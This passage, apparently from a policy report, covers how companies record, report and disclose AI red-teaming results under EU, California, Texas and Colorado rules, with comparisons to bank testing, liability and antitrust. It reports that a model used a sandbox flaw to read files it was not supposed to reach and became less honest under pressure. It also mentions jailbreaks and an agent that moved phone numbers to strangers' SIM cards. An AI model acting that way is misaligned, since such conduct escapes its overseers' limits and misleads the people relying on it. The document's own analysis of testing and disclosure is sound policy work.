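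The requests may also be ones the model is allowed to answer. The same paper examined ten "political" requests from another study, all supposedly forbidden by OpenAI's rules, and judged that only one clearly was, so a model that answered the other nine was not obviously doing anything wrong.

A company can still compare its own results before and after a fix, as the phone company did when the share of attempts that won undue credits fell from 20 to 4 per cent. Both tests have to use the same requests, number of tries, judge and cut-off, and the company has to check a sample of the judge's verdicts on each version. It should also log every attempt and output. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because other researchers' saved data were not detailed enough to reanalyse.

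Clean results need careful wording as well. Suppose a manager thinks an agent is equally likely to cause some harm once in 100 conversations or once in 200. After 520 clean tests, by Kaur's method, the chance of the worse rate falls from 50 per cent to about 7 per cent. If the two possible rates are once in 1,000 and once in 2,000, the same 520 tests only reduce the chance of the worse rate to about 44 per cent. Because "we found no problems" could describe either case, an operation report should state which failure rate the test was large enough to rule out.

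### Using the same records for several outside readers

Four outside documents call for much of the same information. The model report under the EU's Code of Practice and California's transparency report come from the laws on frontier models. The other two are voluntary and open to any company. NIST AI 600-1 (2024) suggests actions for managing the risks of generative AI. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is an international standard for managing AI, and outside firms can certify that a company follows it.

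| What the company records | EU model report | California report (large developers) | NIST AI 600-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version and intended use | Description of the model and its behaviour | Release date, languages, types of output, uses and restrictions | Documentation of the system and its context | Technical documentation |
| Threat model | Risks identified and how they could arise | Summary of catastrophic risk assessments | Mapping of risks, including by red teaming | Risk and impact assessments |
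| Results | Results, with at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation | Summary of results | Red teaming results, analysed before managers rely on them | Evidence of verification and validation |
| Outside testers | Their reports, or the reason for having none | Extent of their involvement | Independent assessors or staff who did not build the system | No set requirement for outside testing |
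| Fixes and retests | Safeguards and their limits | Other steps taken under the company's framework | Planned and documented responses | Corrective action and a check that it worked |
| Release decision | Justification, and conditions that would undermine it | No separate field | Go/no-go criteria and trade-offs | Management's acceptance of residual risk |
| Changes after launch | Updates to the report | New report for a substantially modified model | Monitoring and incident reviews | Monitoring, logs and incident communication |

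The results and the fixes are the most reusable fields, since all four documents have a place for them. A developer can also publish California's report as part of its system card. Signatories to the EU Code keep documentation for ten years after a model goes on the market, while California requires developers to keep for five years the unredacted version of anything they redact. A company that keeps everything for ten years satisfies both.

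None of the four has a set field for the judge, the cut-off score or the number of tries per request, although it is hard to meet the EU Code's requirement for reproducible evaluations without them. A company could complete all four and still publish a success rate that nobody can interpret. They also have no field for disputed severity ratings. An auditor could use one to see where managers had put pressure on the red team.

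The ISO certificate covers how a company manages AI and does not show that a particular product withstood an attack. The EU and California reports focus on very large harms, so the SIM flaw would not belong in either, even if those laws applied to the phone company. The NIST profile and the ISO standard are more useful guides for a business like the phone company.

### The dispute over publication

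People who favour publication want others to be able to check a company's claims and learn from its failures. The phone company has a direct interest because it builds on another company's model. Ofcom considers testing by such businesses particularly important when the model's developer does not share its full results. Publication also informs lawmakers. Scott Singer and colleagues explain in *Trust but Verify* that California designed its law partly to produce evidence about risks for later policies.

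Companies have three main fears about recording and sharing what red teams find. A customer's lawyer could use the records to prove that the company knew about a flaw before launch. Journalists may criticise a developer that reports twenty failures and ignore a rival that reports none. A detailed account of an attack could also help someone repeat it.

The last fear justifies holding back the steps of an attack, but it is a weak reason to hide that the attack worked. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI disclosed that it had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 and what kind of content the jailbreak produced. This tells readers how badly the safeguards failed without giving them a method to copy. But if a flaw is simple and still unfixed, saying where it is may be enough to lead an attacker to it, so publication should wait for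 the fix.

Companies have reason to fear bad publicity, because honest reporting makes them look worse than silence does. Common reporting rules would reduce this disadvantage, but a company acting alone has to accept some of it. Lawsuits are also a real risk, but if findings aren't written down, engineers can't fix the problems and customers will still be harmed.

### Three system cards from late 2026

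The largest developers already publish a good deal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has separate sections for jailbreaks with fixed prompts, jailbreaks over several turns and prompt injection, as well as outside evaluations by AISI and Apollo Research. In its safety overview, OpenAI compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on difficult requests taken from real use and from human red teaming. It reports that the new model gave fewer unsafe answers and fewer needless refusals. The refusal result matters because a model can look safer by refusing everything.

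In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests for hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share not refused therefore fell by about four fifths, from 41 to 8.5 per cent. This is good evidence of progress on those tests, though the figures would overstate the progress if OpenAI had trained Astra on similar attacks. For the reasons above, they can't be compared with another developer's refusal rates.

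Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also from September, reports that during outside testing Mythos 5.1 used a flaw in its sandbox to read files it was not supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity and reported it "for transparency". The card also discloses that the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often follows instructions to lie. Unflattering details like these make a card believable, but outsiders need the criteria behind a "low" rating before they can agree with it.

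OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has two features worth copying. It separates "additional informational assessments" from the evaluations that OpenAI used to judge whether the model had crossed a capability threshold, so readers can tell which tests counted. It also has a public change log, which makes it harder to alter a claim quietly after launch.

SecureBio's report on the same model shows why a developer's card should not be the only account. In a card that covered only the finished product, the developer could truthfully report that the model refused every request in SecureBio's test. Readers would never learn that three weeks before launch, the model had almost stopped refusing when its filters were off. Independent readers also help by examining what developers publish. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, goes through Anthropic's November card section by section,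 with headings such as "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2". Fair or not, Mowshowitz could make such a specific complaint only because Anthropic published the section.

### Who should see what

Companies don't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Under tiered disclosure, each group gets as much detail as it needs.

| Audience | What it should get | What the company can hold back |
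|---|---|---|
| Red team and engineers working on the fix | The full record, including the attack steps | Nothing relevant to the fix |
| Other staff | The failure, its severity and the lesson for their own products | Attack steps |
| Board committee | High-severity findings, disputes, exceptions and overdue fixes | Transcripts, unless a member asks |
| External auditor | Plans, unedited records, and raw evidence for findings the auditor picks | Customers' personal data, where the check doesn't need them |
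| Government | Whatever the law requires, and serious flaws that affect other companies | Unrelated trade secrets |
| Public | What the company tested and how, the failures, the fixes and the remaining risks | Working attack steps, personal data and genuine trade secrets |

A manager can abuse this arrangement by describing almost anything embarrassing as sensitive. As a partial remedy, California's law requires a developer that redacts a published document to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow. Any company can adopt this practice. Anthropic's August risk report includes a section on the scope of redactions. A company should also let someone other than the product's owner decide what to redact, and set a date to review each redaction, since many attack details become harmless once every affected system has the fix.

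The phone company's public notice about the SIM flaw could be three sentences long: "In tests before launch, our agent moved a customer's number to a stranger's SIM card in 3 of 60 attempts. Transfers now require a code sent to the customer's current phone. None of 300 further attempts succeeded." Another phone company could use the notice to decide what to test in its own agent.

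## Whether to start before the law requires it

No law required the phone company to look for the SIM flaw or spend six weeks fixing it. Some people would advise every company to start red teaming now, as the phone company did, while others would advise doing little until the rules settle. Sceptics of both approaches think voluntary programmes can't be relied on, because only a law can bind a company's rivals.

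### Start now, wait, or legislate

People who favour starting now point out that AI products already do harm, and that courts can hold companies liable for it under much older laws. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$800 to a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. A few hours of testing with ordinary customers' questions might well have caught the mistake.

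Companies that start early also influence the rules. California requires large developers to publish the kind of safety framework that several had already written voluntarily. In *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer and colleagues expect the state's early choices, such as how detailed those frameworks must be, to shape how it manages AI risks for years. A company with two years of test records can show regulators what works. The drawback is that it can also lobby for rules it already meets.

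The case for waiting is strongest for small firms. A company that designs its forms and hires its staff around one statute may see the legislature replace that statute. Much of the cost is also fixed. The retailer needed the equivalent of about one full-time employee to run four operations a year. If that job costs $150,000, it equals 5 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of $3 million, but 0.005 per cent for one with sales of $3 billion. A small firm that waits can also learn from the flaws that larger companies publish.

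People who favour legal requirements reply that companies that test carefully lose ground to competitors that don't. Suppose two companies are about to launch rival chatbots, thorough testing takes six weeks, and each week's lead is worth $5 million. If both companies test, neither gains a lead, but if only one does, it loses $30 million, and its customers can't see the benefit of the testing. Each company therefore has a reason to skip the tests whatever the other does. A law that delayed both launches by six weeks would remove that reason.

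How far this argument applies depends on who suffers the harm. The phone company loses its own money when its agent grants undue credits, so it has a reason to test for that whatever its competitors do. When a thief takes over a phone number, the person harmed most is the customer, who may still leave or sue. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, nearly all the victims will be strangers to the developer, so voluntary testing is probably least dependable for that kind of harm.

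### What companies did with their 2023 promises

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight safety commitments to the American government, announced in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The first commitment was to red team new models, using both staff and independent experts. Testers were to give significant attention to weapons, hacking, models' use of tools, models that copy themselves, and social harms such as bias.

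The original promise, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), covered only models more powerful than any already released, so a company with less powerful models could launch a new one without the promise applying. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covered any model more powerful than the company's own previous best. Neither version defined an adequate test. Fortune (2023) noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

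The July document called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations covered much the same issues. Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS, quoted in its *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), called them valuable but said they had to lead to binding regulation.

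Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined how the companies had behaved since. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording, and looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had itself published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or about 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. About half the final scores were "yes", so two people guessing at random would have agreed roughly half the time. The agreement is respectable, but the scores still depended a good deal on judgement.

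The companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, with 13 per cent. The average score for red teaming was only 35 per cent.

| Indicator | Companies with enough public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Internal red teaming | 7 |
| External red teaming | 8 |
| Red teaming of all the risks named in the commitment | 2 (Anthropic and OpenAI) |
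| Published results of adversarial testing (part of a separate commitment on reporting) | 5 |

Six companies scored zero on red teaming (Adobe, Apple, IBM, Inflection, Palantir and Salesforce), but that does not mean they did none. Adobe had described red teaming its image generator, but got no credit because it was unclear which risks it had covered. The overall pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages, because the scoring has some inconsistencies. Amazon got a zero for external red teaming for lack of evidence, even though another row of its score sheet records that it reported using external red teamers. Changing that score would raise the red teaming average to about 38 per cent. The paper also gives two averages for the security of model weights, 17 and 23 per cent, and the gap matches the difference between giving Palantir zero and giving it full marks.

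Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have kept a promise without publishing the evidence, since most of the commitments did not require publication. This is a little too generous to the companies on red teaming, because that commitment also included "publicly disclosing their red-teaming and safety procedures". A company that red-teamed and released a model within the commitment's scope without disclosing its procedures therefore broke part of its promise.

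A harder problem is that nobody measured what the companies were doing before they signed. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the next eight averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group scored higher because its existing business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, part of that group's score reflects what its companies would have done anyway.

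OpenAI and Anthropic have both added provisions to their frameworks that let them take account of what their rivals do. These provisions are better evidence of whether competition weakened the companies' promises over time than a single set of scores, which can't show change. The White House Accord of September 2026 has no penalties, so it gives companies little more reason to keep their promises than the 2023 commitments did.

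The sceptics are right that promises without checks lead to very uneven conduct, but a law would not necessarily do better. Ren and colleagues found companies in China that tested only enough to satisfy regulators. Enforcement also costs money. When Colorado passed its new AI law in 2026, the legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post. The department can use its other staff too, but a budget that small may not deter a company tempted to ignore the law.

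### What kept its value when the rules changed

The White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023) required developers of the most powerful models to report their red team results to the government, along with the steps they had taken to make the models safer. It also gave NIST 270 days to write red teaming guidelines and a generative AI companion to its risk management framework.

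In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that developers report every quarter. The rule was still unfinished on 20 January 2025, when President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order, less than fifteen months after it was signed. A company that had built a system for filing quarterly reports had wasted the money, but its test results were still just as useful to its engineers.

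Some of the order's contents also remained in use after it ended. NIST had published the companion document, NIST AI 600-1, in July 2024, and Texas now names it in a law that protects some companies from liability. California, New York and Illinois use the order's main reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

Colorado better supports the case for waiting. Its 2024 AI Act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, with yearly impact assessments and a risk management programme. It would also have given a defence to companies that discovered and cured a violation through red teaming, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk. The legislature postponed the law to June 2026. In April a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). The governor signed its repeal on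 14 May, before it had taken effect.

Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* lists the duty of care, the assessments, the risk management programme and the defences among the parts removed from Colorado's AI law. The law firm considers the loss of the defences less significant than it appears. That is plausible, because the duties they applied to have largely gone too.

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers software that materially influences decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care, education or public benefits. Companies must tell people that they use it, explain unfavourable decisions and, where commercially reasonable, offer human review. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that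 a legal challenge by xAI could delay it.

The details are still unsettled, and the attorney general has until the day the law takes effect to adopt the rules that explain it. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups have objected to the tight schedule and to possible conflicts with existing laws.

| What a company might have prepared | What it is still good for |
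|---|---|
| A filing system for federal quarterly reports | Very little |
| Red team results and the fixes that followed | Safer products, and the risk summaries that California requires from large developers |
| Internal reviews based on NIST AI 600-1 | A possible defence in Texas |
| Impact assessments for Colorado's 2024 law | Source material for the descriptions of known limitations that Colorado will require from developers |
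| A legal strategy built on Colorado's red teaming defence | Nothing in Colorado |
| Logs of versions and changes | Colorado's new duty to keep compliance records for three years |

On this record, a small company can sensibly put off paperwork designed for one particular law, but gains much less by putting off the tests. It can also run a smaller programme than the retailer's. One operation a year, with two weeks of testing by one person and two more person-weeks for planning, retesting and writing up, takes four person-weeks, a twelfth of the retailer's 48. At the same rate of pay, that costs about $12,500, or 0.4 per cent of sales for a company with $3 million in sales. A firm that can afford only this should test for the worst thing its product could do to a customer.

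A small firm also cannot assume that the law will exempt it. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that Colorado's new law applies to organisations of any size, including nonprofits. California's rules on automated decisions, which start on the same day, apply only to businesses that have revenue above roughly $28 million, have personal data on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn more than half of their revenue from selling or sharing such data.

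### How banks went from invitation to obligation

Banks have already gone from voluntary to compulsory red teaming of their computer systems. In 2014 the Bank of England launched CBEST, a scheme for testing how well financial firms withstand realistic cyberattacks. A specialist firm studies who might attack a bank and how. Testers then imitate those attackers against the bank's live systems, and only a few employees there know about the test. Afterwards the bank agrees a plan for repairs, and its regulators see the results.

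The idea spread to the Netherlands and then to the rest of the EU. In 2018 the European Central Bank published TIBER-EU, a common method that national authorities could choose to adopt. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, then made such tests compulsory at least every three years for the larger or more important financial firms that authorities select.

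Much of the voluntary method carried over into the compulsory tests. DORA required the EU's financial regulators to write the detailed rules in accordance with TIBER-EU, so they kept the study of likely attackers, the tests on live systems and the secrecy from defenders. They also made compulsory a previously optional exercise in which attackers and defenders review the test together afterwards. A bank that had done a TIBER test in 2022 therefore had little to relearn in 2025, and it had found some of its weaknesses three years earlier than a bank that waited.

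This is good evidence that early practice can shape later law, but CBEST was less voluntary than the White House commitments. The Bank of England supervises British banks and can put pressure on one that declines to take part. By 2015 its Financial Policy Committee wanted supervisors to ensure that the most important firms completed the tests. AI companies had no comparable supervisor in 2023, and most still don't. Britain, where the scheme began, is also outside the EU, so DORA does not apply there and CBEST continues.

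AI test results are also harder to judge, because people can disagree about whether a chatbot's answer did harm, while a bank's testers can easily tell whether they reached the payment system. A bank could lose its own money in a successful attack, so it has a reason to test that an AI developer may lack when other people would bear the harm. Testing every three years would be nearly useless for the phone company's agent, because its supplier may replace the underlying model several times in that period.

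AI companies could still copy one part of the arrangement. The central banks ran the voluntary scheme, saw the results and helped turn it into rules, so the lessons carried over into the law. The government institutes that now test frontier models could do the same if they record which methods find real problems.

### What red teaming is worth in court

Texas still rewards red teaming directly. Under the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, a court may not hold a defendant liable if the defendant discovered the violation through testing, "including adversarial testing or red-team testing". A company can also get protection for violations it finds in an internal review if it substantially complies with NIST AI 600-1 or another recognised framework.

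The defence has limited value because, as Ferraro and Saber (2025) note in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, the law prohibits only a few intentional harms, such as deliberately building a system that encourages suicide or setting out to discriminate unlawfully. Red teams mostly find unintended failures. If a chatbot encourages self-harm against its designers' wishes, its maker has probably not broken this law and doesn't need the defence. The attorney general also can't seek penalties over a system that nobody has deployed, so a flaw the company finds and fixes before launch carries no risk of a fine under this law.

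Even after launch, a company has 60 days to fix a violation once the attorney general notifies it. The law's sponsor, Giovanni Capriglione, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that businesses will avoid penalties if they fix the problem. A violation that can't be fixed carries a penalty of up to $200,000.

Colorado's old defence protected a company that discovered a violation and cured it, but the Texas defence mentions only discovery. Read literally, it would protect a company that found a violation through red teaming and left it in place. A judge may well refuse to read it that way, and carrying on after the discovery could itself be evidence of intent, so relying on the literal reading would be unwise.

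Red team records may be more useful in Texas before a case reaches court. After a consumer complains, the attorney general can require a company to disclose the measures it uses to evaluate its system, the system's known limitations and how it monitors the system. Ferraro and Saber expect this power to expose many private businesses to regulatory review. A company with a test plan, a list of findings and proof of fixes can answer within days.

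The same records can hurt a company that did nothing about the problems they reveal. In 1981 a California appeal court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages against Ford, down from the jury's $125 million, over a Pinto that caught fire after another car hit it from behind. Ford's own crash tests had revealed the weakness in the fuel system, and a repair would have cost a few dollars a car. Without the tests, the victims would have found it much harder to prove that Ford knew about the weakness.

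Colorado's new law creates a similar risk. Until 2030, the attorney general must generally give a company 60 days to fix a curable violation, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Developers must tell their business customers about the known limitations and risks of their software. If a red team finds that a hiring tool misreads foreign qualifications, and the developer keeps this from the employers who use the tool, the dated finding could help prove that the violation was knowing.

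A company takes a legal risk if it avoids testing so that it has no known limitations to disclose, because courts can also hold it responsible for what it should have known. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats without working radios missed the weather forecast and lost their barges in a storm off the American coast. No statute required radios and few tug owners supplied them, but the appeal court still held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an available precaution. As red teaming becomes cheaper and more common, AI companies will find it harder to argue that a reasonable business would have skipped it.

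Some companies hope to keep findings secret by sending them through their lawyers. American law protects confidential requests for legal advice, but not the underlying facts, and often not a report that the company would have commissioned anyway. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over an outside security firm's report on a data breach. The bank's lawyers had arranged the report, but the court found that the bank would have wanted a similar one for business reasons. Routine red teaming looks even more like ordinary business. Sending every finding through a lawyer would also slow down the engineers who have to fix the problems.

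A company protects itself better by resolving what its red team finds. The phone company's record of the SIM flaw shows that the red team found the problem on 2 March, and that the company then launched without the dangerous feature, built a fix and tested it 300 times. The record would be awkward in court if it ended on 2 March. Testers should describe what happened and how often, and leave words such as "negligent" to lawyers, who can advise separately on what the facts mean.

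### What competitors may agree on

If competition discourages testing, companies might agree to test for longer or to hold back dangerous models. Competition law limits such agreements. The United States bans those that unreasonably restrain trade, and the EU has a similar rule. A good motive is not enough to make an agreement legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a professional association's ban on competitive bidding by engineers. The association had argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger.

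Sharing information about attacks carries much less antitrust risk than agreeing on launch dates. In 2014 the two American antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A jailbreak that works on several companies' models is a similar threat, although the statement did not address chatbots. The 2023 commitments also encouraged companies to share information about attempts to get round safeguards. Wang and colleagues credited seven of the 16 companies with belonging to a forum that shares information on risks, mostly because they were members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association.

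A joint decision to delay products is legally riskier, because it reduces what customers can buy. The coordinated pausing scheme that GovAI published would therefore need careful legal design, and perhaps a government's explicit permission. Each company can still decide on its own to stop when a test goes badly, and can publish the rule it follows. A legislature can also require every company to meet the same test, which would remove the need for an agreement.

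Competition law also bars companies from agreeing with each other to do less. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler on technology for cleaning diesel exhaust. The three could clean emissions better than the law required, but had agreed not to compete on doing so. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the arrangement. AI companies that privately agreed to test no more than the legal minimum could face the same kind of case.
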